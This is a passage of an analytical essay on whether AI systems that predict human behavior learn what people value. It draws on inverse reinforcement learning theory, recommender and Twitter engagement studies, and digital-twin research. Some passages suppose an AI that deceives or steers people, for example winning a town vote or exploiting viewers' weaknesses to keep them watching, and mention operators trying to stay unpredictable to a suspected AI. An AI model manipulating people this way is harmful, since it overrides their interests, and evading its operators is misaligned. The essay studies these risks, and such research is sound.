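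Dennett adds that someone who went into enough physical detail might have foreseen Ella's death when neither Brown nor Jones could be sure of it. That person would have predicted her better than either interpreter, but would not have learned which of them had described her desires correctly. An AI could likewise become much better at predicting people without learning more exactly what they want.

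### Predicting people without their desires

Dennett assumes that people normally predict each other by attributing beliefs and desires. Andrews (2012), in *Do Apes Read Minds?*, argues that we use many methods and that attributing beliefs and desires plays only a minor part. Her view is a *pluralistic folk psychology*, where "folk psychology" is the philosophers' term for our everyday understanding of other people.

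On this view, Mrs. Gardner can predict that her husband will bring wine without considering his mind, because he said he would and people generally do what they say they will do. Andrews gives the similar case of asking a bank teller for $100. She expects to get the money, as she does from a cash machine, because both have always paid out before and it is their function to do so.

Knowing what people believe and want often isn't enough to predict what they will do. Suppose you know that Mary can't stand Fred and believes he will be at a meeting. She may stay away, or she may come because she takes her job seriously. Andrews would rather know whether Mary has said she is coming. Or suppose Curt wants a delicious cone and likes ten of the fifteen flavors in an ice cream shop. You can rule out five flavors, but you can't tell which of the other ten he will order. If he orders pistachio 80 percent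 of the time, though, pistachio is a good bet.

She also describes an experiment in which attributing desires did little to help people predict behavior, because the behavior depended on a bias. Shaun Nichols and colleagues gave some people a lottery ticket and let others choose one of three, then offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $6.29 on average, and the others asked for $1.60. Other people watched one of two videos of the procedure and predicted the price. Their average guesses were $4.62 and $3.47, a difference too small to be statistically significant. They could presumably see that everyone wanted money, but they didn't know that choosing a ticket makes people value it more.

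Andrews draws four everyday methods from social psychology:

- **The situation.** People stop at stop signs and wear coats in northern winters. When researchers asked how long a student named Paul would train for a track meet, people mostly preferred to know how long he had trained the week before, not how hardworking his best friend thought he was.
- **Oneself.** In a study at Stanford, researchers asked students to walk around campus wearing a board that read "Repent!" Those who agreed estimated that more than half of other students would agree too. Those who refused put it at less than a quarter.
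- **Stereotypes.** These can be badly wrong, but not always. In one study, people were fairly accurate about what share of men and of women supported various policies.
- **Traits.** People expect a generous colleague to be generous again. This works well in the setting where they noticed the trait and much less well elsewhere, since a confident lecturer may be shy at a small dinner.

An obvious objection is that these methods implicitly rely on attributing beliefs and desires. In his review of Andrews's book *Do Apes Read Minds?*, Van Leeuwen (2013) suggests that calling someone selfish already attributes a desire to them. He makes the same point about predictions based on a person's situation. Andrews predicts that a cyclist who has just finished a long ride will go to the kitchen for water, but Van Leeuwen would predict this only if the cyclist knew where the kitchen was. Many cognitive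 scientists think that people keep track of what others know and want quickly and unconsciously.

Andrews answers that a trait can stand for a group of behaviors. Therapists have taught some autistic children to connect smiling with the word "happy", and "happy" with laughing and hugging. She argues that these children can then predict what a happy person will do, even though they haven't learned to attribute beliefs and desires. Van Leeuwen isn't persuaded by her arguments, but he concludes only that the question remains open. He also notes that Andrews's larger aim, explaining how apes understand each other, requires only that some predictions work without attributing beliefs and desires.

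You can tell the two apart by changing what the person knows. Suppose you expect Sue to give to a hunger charity because she is generous, and then she learns that its director has been stealing the money. If "generous" only meant that Sue gives to charities, you would still expect her to give. If you now expect her to give to a different charity, you have been treating her generosity as a desire to help the hungry. The same test works on Mrs. Gardner. The rule that people do what they say is enough to predict her husband on a normal evening, but if the wine shop is closed, it helps to know that he wants to impress his boss.

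Andrews accepts something like this for unusual cases. When habit, character and circumstances can't explain someone's behavior, others in her group have to ask what her reasons were before they can predict what she will do next. Andrews thinks humans developed a theory of mind because they needed to explain surprising behavior. She also says she probably thinks about beliefs and desires when guessing where an enemy will strike next, though she expects to be right less often than when she predicts that a waiter will bring her coffee.

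Most of the predictions an AI needs to make about people resemble the waiter example. With records of millions of people, it could predict much behavior from habits and base rates, including much that would be unfamiliar to any one person. But an AI trying to steer people will put some of them in situations they have never faced, and its operators, if they suspect it, will try to be unpredictable. In those cases, even on Andrews's view, the AI has a reason to work out what people believe and want.

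Her claims about deception fit this fairly well. In a passage on deception that Van Leeuwen quotes, she claims that having a theory of mind helps only in predicting others who have one. He objects that he can predict where his cat will look for its catnip mouse by knowing that it believes the mouse is under the sofa, even if the cat has no theory about him. He seems right. The dispute makes little difference for an AI that deceives humans, because humans do have a theory of mind.

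Some deceptions don't require a model of the people being deceived. A company that notices that customers never read the last page of a contract can put a fee there without considering what any of them believe. This works as long as customers keep behaving the same way. Whether language models can persuade people without modeling them is an empirical question.

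## Why behavior alone does not reveal what people value

An AI that had someone's complete policy could predict what she would do in any situation, but it could not work out what she wants from the policy alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, by showing that every possible set of wants is consistent with everything she does.

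Their result belongs to *inverse reinforcement learning*, a field in which researchers try to infer the reward function behind people's behavior, much as economists estimate what shoppers prefer from what they buy.

### Three accounts of a smoker

On his way to work, Leo passes a shop that sells single cigarettes. He buys and smokes one if the price is below $3, and otherwise goes without. This rule is his whole policy, π, for cigarettes.

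In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, Leo's reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. His planner p, which includes his biases, turns a reward function into a policy, so his behavior is p(R). A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with his policy π if p(R) = π.

Leo may enjoy smoking. Suppose a cigarette gives him a reward of 0.6, each dollar he spends subtracts 0.2, and going without gives him 0. If a cigarette costs $1, the reward for smoking is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so he smokes. If it costs $4, the reward is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so he doesn't. His planner just picks the action with the higher reward.

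He may instead dislike smoking but have a compulsion that takes over whenever a cigarette costs less than $3. Or he may dislike smoking, want to get rid of his money, and always do the opposite of what he wants.

| Account of Leo | Reward for smoking at $1 | Reward for smoking at $4 | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys smoking | 0.4 | −0.2 | Takes the higher reward |
| Has a compulsion | −0.3 | −0.9 | Smokes below $3, whatever he wants |
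| Acts against every wish | −0.4 | 0.2 | Takes the lower reward |

All three accounts predict the same purchases at every price. The shop only needs to know about the $3 threshold, because a price just below it brings in the most money from Leo under every account. His sister, who is thinking of asking the shop to stop serving him, also needs to know which account is true. When cigarettes cost $1, a ban would leave him 0.4 worse off if he enjoys smoking, but 0.3 better off if he has a compulsion and 0.4 better off if he acts against every wish.

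### Any values fit any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their one-line proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives, as Leo's compulsion does. You could therefore claim that Leo wants only to breed orchids, and nothing he does would refute you. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that you can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

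Someone who wants to help Leo can't safely ignore the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about *regret*, which is how far a plan falls short of the best one. For any plan a helper adopts, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible. Suppose Leo's sister can't tell whether a $1 cigarette is worth 0.4 or −0.4 to him. A ban has a regret of 0.4 if he enjoys smoking, and leaving him alone has a regret of 0.4 if he acts against every wish. If she tosses a coin to decide, her expected regret is 0.2 in both cases, and no other plan guarantees a lower expected regret.

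### Whether simplicity picks out the right account

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. They describe three *degenerate* pairs, which fit any policy perfectly but are useless as accounts of what someone wants:

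- **(p_π, 0):** Leo wants nothing, and his planner carries out his policy anyway.
- **(p_g, R_π):** Leo gets a reward of 1 for whatever he actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and his planner greedily takes the highest immediate reward. If he trips on the stairs, he wanted to trip.
- **(−p_g, −R_π):** Leo gets −1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, and his planner takes the lowest immediate reward. Everything he does is a mistake.

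Suppose the simplest pair compatible with Leo's policy takes a billion bits to write down. A few more instructions apply its planner to its reward function, which gives the policy, and a few more turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. So each degenerate pair takes at most slightly more than a billion bits in any reasonable programming language. The language has to be reasonable because someone could design one in which the correct account of Leo is written as "0". Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

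This argument doesn't yet show that a preference for simplicity would lead us to a degenerate pair. If the correct pair were the simplest, that preference would still favor it, though only by those few instructions. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also argue that the correct pair is considerably more complex, though they leave this as a conjecture. Their main reason is that it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A correct account would have to separate the effect of the digits from each person's taste for chocolate. People also disagree, across cultures and within them, about which choices are irrational, and they sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument.

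The conjecture could well be false. Leo's real wants and weaknesses presumably help cause his behavior. Although they are complicated, the behavior is too, so its shortest description might include them.

Even then, a preference for simplicity would leave one serious rival account. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R then gives p(−(−R)), which is p(R). Every account of Leo therefore has a counterpart that predicts the same behavior but gives him the opposite values and makes him as bad at pursuing them as he was good at pursuing the originals. The counterpart is almost as simple, because "take the lowest" is as short an instruction as "take the highest", and a single instruction reverses every sign in R. A preference for simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to choose between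 the two, whether or not the conjecture is true.

A commenter called Veedrac objected that simplicity might still distinguish a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who incompetently pursues bad ones. Armstrong replied, in *preferences as an instinctive stance*, that a person's preferences are an interpretation others choose for some purpose, rather than a fact about the person. This goes further than the theorem, which shows only that behavior doesn't settle what Leo wants. Something else could still settle it, such as whether he feels pleasure when he smokes.

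### When new situations help

Inferring a person's reward function is much easier if you already know that they are rational, but some ambiguity remains even then, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognized when they introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh point out that part of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling all of someone's rewards or adding 5 to each only changes the units. The rest arises because you have seen the person in too few situations.

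An agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y on the way. If you move the walls and find that it settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, you learn that it values y, and roughly how much.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can arrange any environment needs very few experiments. To find an agent's favorite among 16 states, the experimenter pairs them up and lets the agent choose within every pair at once, which leaves 8 candidates, then 4, then 2, then 1. Four more experiments find the state it likes least. The experimenter then offers each remaining state against a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Ten rounds of this give the value of every state to within about a thousandth of the full range.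 (No experiment can rule out that the agent wants nothing, since an indifferent agent might do anything, so they set that case aside.)

Many researchers assume instead that people are *noisily rational*, meaning they choose better options more often, but not always. In the usual model, the odds of choosing one action over another are e^(β × the difference in value), where β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. If Leo enjoyed smoking and his β were 5, he would smoke 88 percent of the time at $1 and 27 percent at $4. Someone who knew β could calculate the strength of his preferences from these frequencies.

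Some ambiguity remains even with unlimited data of this kind. Suppose one hiker loves every meter of climbing as much as she hates every meter of descent, while another doesn't care about height at all. On any round trip, the first hiker's gains and losses cancel, so both hikers choose the same routes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, identified exactly which reward functions remain possible for rational and noisily rational agents. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes an early proof of this limit to economists in 2002. Observing the agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

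These methods don't help with Leo because they all assume a known planner. If Amin and Singh ran their procedure on a Leo who acts against every wish, they would record his worst outcome as his favorite and his favorite as his worst, and every further experiment would confirm the mistake. His policy already covers every situation, including those in which someone coerces or manipulates him. A new experiment only reveals another part of that policy, so it can't distinguish (p, R) from (−p, −R), which both produce the same policy.

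### What an agent learns by changing people's circumstances

An agent that has only watched people can go wrong when it begins to act on them. Suppose a raffle ticket wins half the time. Someone who values winning at 1 and losing at −1 gets 0 from it on average, and so does someone with the opposite values. Both respond to the ticket in the same way until the organizer raises the chance of winning to 90 percent, which makes it worth 0.8 to the first person and −0.8 to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever a change affects what people's actions lead to, because the reward functions that fit the old behavior can assign any value to the actions the change affects.

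Beliefs create a similar problem. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an observer trying to predict which of two treatments a medical AI will choose. The AI knows exactly how well each works on its usual patients, but the new patients take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two models of the disease fit everything the observer has seen. Under one, the first treatment scores 0.8 on the new patients and the second scores 0.2. Under the other, they score 0.4 and 0.8. The observer can't predict the AI's choice without knowing which model the AI has learned. The same reasoning applies to an AI predicting people. Bellot and colleagues also derive limits on what such an agent might do, which sometimes rule out particular choices.

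So the AI behind the developer can't rely on the town's past votes if it tries something new, such as offering every dog owner a fenced field elsewhere. It could learn more about how residents respond by testing the offer on a few of them, and some of what it learned would look like knowledge of their motives. But every result would fit (−p, −R) and (p, R) equally well, and the AI could win the vote with either.

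Manipulation shows especially clearly that predicting people differs from knowing their values. Suppose manipulative advertising leads Ruth to campaign for the sale of the town's park. Armstrong and Mindermann show that their model can describe this in at least two ways. Ruth may still be rational and now want the town to sell the park, or her values may not have changed and the advertising may have taken control of what she does. Both descriptions predict her behavior before and after the advertising. Armstrong and Mindermann propose treating an action as overriding someone's values if it puts that person in a situation where their own behavior serves those values badly. But applying this test to Ruth requires already knowing her values.

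### How much the policy leaves out

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, sum up the result as H(R, p) > H(π), where H is an observer's uncertainty in bits. The observer is more uncertain about someone's reward function (R) and planner (p) together than about their policy (π). The reward function and planner determine the policy, but an observer who learns the policy is still somewhat uncertain about the other two.

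Suppose Leo's price threshold is equally likely to be any of eight amounts, and he is equally likely to smoke from enjoyment or compulsion, whatever the threshold. Learning the threshold takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and learning both the threshold and why he smokes takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A perfect record of his purchases provides the 3 bits about the threshold but no information about why he smokes.

Gorman and Armstrong also assume that an observer who knew the policy and the planner could work out the reward function. This assumption fails if Leo has a compulsion, because his planner then ignores what he wants. They acknowledge that it isn't true in general, and say that they exclude only preferences that wouldn't affect what a person does in any conceivable circumstance. Such preferences are of no use to an AI that predicts people only as a means to its other goals. Gorman and Armstrong argue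 that knowing the policy is enough to make an AI powerful, since it can foresee how people will react to whatever it does. They illustrate the danger with a simulated video recommender.

### The assumptions people share

Leo's sister would dismiss the idea that he acts against every wish he has, and nearly everyone would agree with her. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about each other that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as reasoning fairly well. One of Gorman and Armstrong's examples is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that a person's moral values should outrank their tastes when the two conflict.

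*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes a limit on how far each person falls short of the best behavior, and shows that observing more people can then only shrink the set of possible reward functions. If you assume that Leo's choices never fall more than 0.2 short of the best behavior, you can reject both the compulsion in the table and the account in which he acts against every wish. But if he is addicted, you will wrongly conclude that he enjoys smoking, and more data about him won't correct the mistake.

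More realistic assumptions reduce this risk. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lists earlier work in which researchers inferred rewards more accurately by modeling people's uncertainty or learning how their choices fall short. However, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) think that no realistic model of how people's wants lead to their behavior will ever be entirely correct, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the values researchers infer with it.

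Asking Leo what he wants doesn't settle the question, because his words are also part of his policy. Whatever he wants, some planner would have him say he wishes he could quit, so saying it doesn't by itself show that he has a compulsion. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) compares such statements to a dishonest politician's speech, which you wouldn't take as a literal report of what the politician believes. For the same reason, an AI could read every psychology paper and learn only that people write such papers.

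Armstrong describes an optimistic case in which a few labeled examples are enough. If someone tells the AI that a particular effect is a bias and that people are at least weakly rational, it may work out what people mean by "preference" and then use everything they have written about it. In his pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too entangled for this. For instance, moral feelings about purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust. In a comment on the essay, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. People discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences, so such differences may help reveal biases.

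An AI trained on human writing has seen a great many descriptions of people's motives, so it could probably predict which account of Leo his sister, his doctor and Leo himself would accept. This is consistent with the theorem, since their judgments are behavior too. The theorem implies only that nothing in the behavior makes those judgments correct. If they are correct, an AI that could predict them would have the right answer available, even if it never used it.

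Observing people's reasoning might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money. Or she may be attracted to him, infer from his confidence that he has a better hand, and want to flatter him by letting him win. Someone who could read her reasoning like a program might find either that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is high, or that she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is low. This would show what she wants, but only if the observer could tell which parts of her brain represent the cards, Bob's manner and winning. The brain doesn't show this on its own, so the observer would need assumptions here as well.

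### What a real learner might find useful

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem establishes that perfect prediction doesn't logically require knowing what people value, but it doesn't show what a real AI would learn. In their model, the observer already has the whole policy, meaning what someone does in every situation, whereas a real AI has to predict behavior it hasn't seen from limited data. A reward function can help greatly with that, because it is usually much shorter than a full description of the policy and often still applies when the situation changes.

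*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives an example from economics. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied too little for past data to show directly what a cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues inferred Danish drivers' preferences and used them to simulate the car market under other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on gas could raise more revenue, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and make most citizens better off.

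An AI with limited data might well learn a similar model of people because it helps with prediction. But if you reversed every Danish driver's preferences in the model and had them all choose what they least wanted, it would predict the same car sales, revenue and emissions. The only difference is that most citizens would now be worse off. Economists reject the reversed version because they assume that people mostly try to get what they want, but a government interested only in revenue could use either version.

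## What existing predictors of human behavior have learned about values

Recommender systems and language models already predict people's behavior with some success, and their mistakes give some evidence of how much they have learned about what people value.

### A recommender that knows everything

Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that picks one video a day for a user from 1,000 new ones and scores a point whenever she watches it to the end. Each video has ten features, rated from 0 to 1. Five are things she might enjoy, such as the genre and the story, and five are tricks that keep people watching, such as cliffhangers. The user has ten matching numbers, five for her tastes and five for how susceptible she is to each trick. If Δ_R is the distance between the video and her tastes, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses, she finishes it with probability

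e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

She benefits only from a video's match with her tastes. A video is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to her, and whatever else she would have done is worth 0. Suppose one video suits her tastes (Δ_R² = 0.07) but uses tricks that don't work on her (Δ_p² = 0.70). She finishes it with probability 0.46, and it is worth +3 to her. Another video suits her a little less (Δ_R² = 0.12), but its tricks work well on her (Δ_p² = 0.14). She finishes it with probability 0.77, and it is worth −2 to her.

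Gorman and Armstrong compared five versions of a video recommender. Four try to get a simulated user to finish as many videos as possible. The first starts out knowing nothing about her, the second knows her tastes, the third knows her weaknesses, and the fourth knows both. The fifth also knows both, but always picks the video that best suits her tastes. Averaged over 150 simulated users, the fourth version got people to finish about 77 percent of its videos, and the fifth about 46 percent. The fourth gave users an average reward of about −2.4, so they would have been better off doing something else, while the fifth gave them about +3. The fourth version has a complete record of users' preferences, but serves those preferences only as far as that keeps people watching.

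The other versions learned from which videos users finished, and gradually came to behave like the maximizer. The one that knew only people's tastes began by showing them videos that suited them fairly well, then chose worse ones as it learned which tricks worked. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values. In their simulation, though, this difference lasts only until the system learns what it didn't know at the start.

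The formula treats all ten features alike, so a system could learn a user's ten numbers and reach 77 percent without representing which five concern things she enjoys. That distinction affects only her reward, which the system never observes. Because Gorman and Armstrong chose the formula, we can't learn from the simulation how separate enjoyment and tricks are for real people.

### What engagement tells a platform

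Companies usually train recommenders to predict clicks, views and other engagement. In April 2023, for example, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply or linger on a tweet for two minutes. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that engagement signals mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions.

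Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then saw these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

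Users rated the tweets from Twitter's ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets from accounts they followed. They rated the ranking's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranking also favored tweets that expressed anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and hostility toward the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with this ranking than with the most recent tweets. Its predictions were therefore good enough to hold people's attention, but hardly better than sorting by time at finding what they said they wanted. Sorting by time already reflected some of their preferences, since users had chosen which accounts to follow. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, so the exact figures may not hold for all users.

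Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers. The new ranking was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The readers' yes or no answers after each tweet were current preferences, which some of them might not endorse on reflection.

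A platform that sincerely wanted to make its users happy could make the same mistake. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare it to a party host who sees that you have emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though you may have hoped someone would take it away.

In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and only the thoughtful side's preferences count as hers. After each item, her thoughtful side still wants more with probability q. Her impulsive side moves on to the next item with probability p, whatever her thoughtful side wants. Each item is worth v on average while her thoughtful side is interested and nothing afterward, and always takes up time that is worth W to her elsewhere. A visit therefore begins with items she values, 1/(1 − q) of them on average, and ends with items she consumes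 only on impulse, p/(1 − p) of them on average:

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.9 and p = 0. She looks at 10 items on average and gets a benefit of 10. If the platform switches to more compulsive content and p rises to 0.9, she looks at 19 items and her benefit falls to 1. If it instead finds content that interests her for longer, and q rises to about 0.947 while p stays at 0, she also looks at 19 items, but her benefit rises to 19. The platform can't use the length of her visits to tell these two changes apart.

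The system does get one signal about the user's welfare, because her thoughtful side decides whether to visit at all. In the compulsive case, visits are longest when p is about 0.909. She then looks at 20 items and gets no benefit, and if p rises any further, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p varies, engagement peaks exactly where the user's benefit reaches zero. A system that maximizes engagement therefore benefits from learning where that point is, but not from learning how much better off she would be with less. With other kinds of content, benefit and engagement can rise together, at least up to a point.

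Ratings bring a system closer to what people value, because a person who rates a movie has already seen it. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from MovieLens, a movie-rating site that asked members in 2023 and 2024 how they expected to rate movies they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the movie at least a day later. The members' guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that Chen and colleagues trained on up to 33 million ratings.

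The trained recommenders did about as well as members at ranking one person's movies, and at least as well on old movies that many people had rated. Where they did worse, they probably lacked information. A member may know that the trailer didn't interest her, or that a friend whose taste she trusts loved the movie, and the site records neither. The sample covers only movies that members later watched and rated, and members ignored 98.8 percent of the site's questions.

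### Predicting choices in experiments

Language models can predict a much wider range of behavior. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained further on more than 10 million choices that some 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In tests on people who were not in its training data, Centaur gave the choice a person actually made an average probability of about 64 percent, compared with about 57 percent for psychologists' specialized models and 56 percent for the original Llama. Centaur also predicted behavior better than Llama in new kinds of experiment, including ones on logical reasoning and moral decisions.

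Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was relying on shortcuts. They took four of the tasks on which it did best and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". Centaur's predictions got worse but were still better than the specialized models' on all four tasks. On two of them, this was true even when Centaur was given only a person's earlier choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur exploits statistical patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers, and doesn't truly understand the tasks.

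Liu and Ding's results show that Centaur can predict many choices without using information about what people are trying to achieve. It is still reasonable for a predictor to use earlier choices, since they are evidence of what someone will do next. Results from four tasks don't undermine the whole project, as an outside commentator acknowledged in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, and Liu and Ding did not address Centaur's success in new kinds of experiment.

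*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a model can predict most of a person's choices without capturing what the person wants. A player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. One pays out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the payout rates swap after 50 rounds. The rule "same choice as last time" predicts most of the player's choices. It fails mainly when the player switches machines, which is when the player's desire for the reward shows. If you let the rule play the game itself, it will mostly stick with the better machine even after that machine's payout rate drops to 20 percent.

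Centaur had some of the same trouble. It predicted a simulated player's choices better than Llama did, but when it played the game itself, it adapted less well than Llama, and in some runs it never switched. In a second task, people explore more when they have more rounds left. Centaur failed to reproduce this, although Binz and colleagues had reported that it scored about as well as people on that task. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step toward a model of behavior without cognition. The evidence about values is limited in any case, because the instructions in many of these experiments tell people what to aim for, so a model can predict how people pursue points without having learned what they would pursue without instructions.

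In a follow-up, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected data from 208,021 participants and used it to test models before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a language model into a useful assistant. Post-trained models were consistently worse at predicting people. The effect was small, but in one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen, it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over recent generations, on a scale where 0.2 counts as small. The researchers suggest that post-training replaces human biases with correct answers. If so, training a model to give people good answers can make it a worse predictor of the answers they would give themselves. (Post-training doesn't have to do this, since Centaur's extra training improved its predictions even on new tasks.)

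### Simulating particular people

Predicting how Ruth will vote on her town's park means predicting one individual. Researchers have tried to simulate individuals by giving a language model information about someone and asking it to answer as that person would. These simulations are often called *digital twins*.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys and repeated them two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted their answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

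| Basis for the prediction | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interviews directly stated individuals' answers to about one question in ten, and contained some evidence the model could use to infer their answers to another four in ten.

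The interviews and surveys didn't help predict what participants did in games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions missed people's choices by 0.27 on average with demographic facts alone and by 0.29 with the interviews and surveys added. Predicting the average choice for every participant missed by 0.28. The simulations acted too much like people trying to earn as much as possible. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect what they do when money is at stake. Twitter's ranking, by contrast, could predict what people did but not what they said they wanted.

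Other studies have had less success even at predicting what people say. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and tested them in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. On a scale where random answers score 0.629, the twins scored 0.748. A model given only demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, and one given no information about them scored 0.734. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.20.

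Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain that a simulation can score well while capturing little about the individual, because when most people give similar answers, predicting the average for everyone is rarely far off. They therefore looked at how each person differs from the average. In one dataset, where people had answered the same questions twice, about 61 percent of the variation in these differences was stable, and most of it was specific to particular questions. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people and cilantro less. The model captured about a tenth of this question-specific variation, while people's own earlier answers captured 58 percent. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires, where a low average error can mean only that the model has predicted typical scores.

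Further training on people's answers did not fix the problem either. It increased the spread of answers in one set of twins from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, but it made the twins worse at predicting which person would give which answer.

Park and colleagues' better results may come partly from the questions they asked. Ahn and colleagues found that their model captured far more of the differences between people in their support for policies than on other topics. A person's political and social attitudes tend to go together, so a model can infer one from the others. It could probably guess from Ruth's other opinions whether she opposes selling the park. Her feeling that the sale would betray the family who gave the land is less connected to her other opinions, so a twin would probably miss it unless she had said something related.

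The twins' errors in Peng and colleagues' studies followed a pattern. The twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly and to reason better than the people they represented. They were also more trusting and more willing to pay taxes for other people's health care. You might hope that such a twin is wrong about what Ruth thinks today because it is closer to what she would think if she were better informed.

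The evidence suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the twins drift toward the model's default answers. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. Some people might agree with the default answers on reflection, but the model would give much the same answers for people who wouldn't.

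None of these studies could have detected knowledge of what people would conclude on reflection. They compared predictions with what people did, or with what they said at the time or two weeks later. If a twin had given the answer that Ruth would reach only after ten years of thought, the researchers would have counted it as a mistake.

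## Whether predicting moral deliberation reveals idealized values

Predicting what someone will do next week rarely depends on knowing what she would conclude after years of thought. But people think about right and wrong, and their conclusions sometimes change how they vote and what they tolerate. A London merchant trying in 1783 to estimate a Jamaican sugar plantation's profits fifty years ahead would have needed to foresee the success of the campaign against slavery, which Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish in most of the British Empire.

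The best argument that a good predictor must know idealized values generalizes from cases like this:

1. People reason about right and wrong, alone and with each other.
2. Their conclusions change what they do, including how they vote, which laws they pass and what they resist.
3. An agent with long-range goals needs to forecast what people will do, so it needs to forecast those conclusions.
4. Idealized values are the conclusions people would reach if they carried the same reasoning far enough.
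5. So an agent that forecasts people well enough, over a long enough period, knows their idealized values.

Predicting everyday behavior gives an agent a reason to learn what people want now and, according to this argument, how their wants will change. Each of the four premises is partly true, but the conclusion needs stronger versions of them than the evidence supports.

### What a weekend of discussion changes

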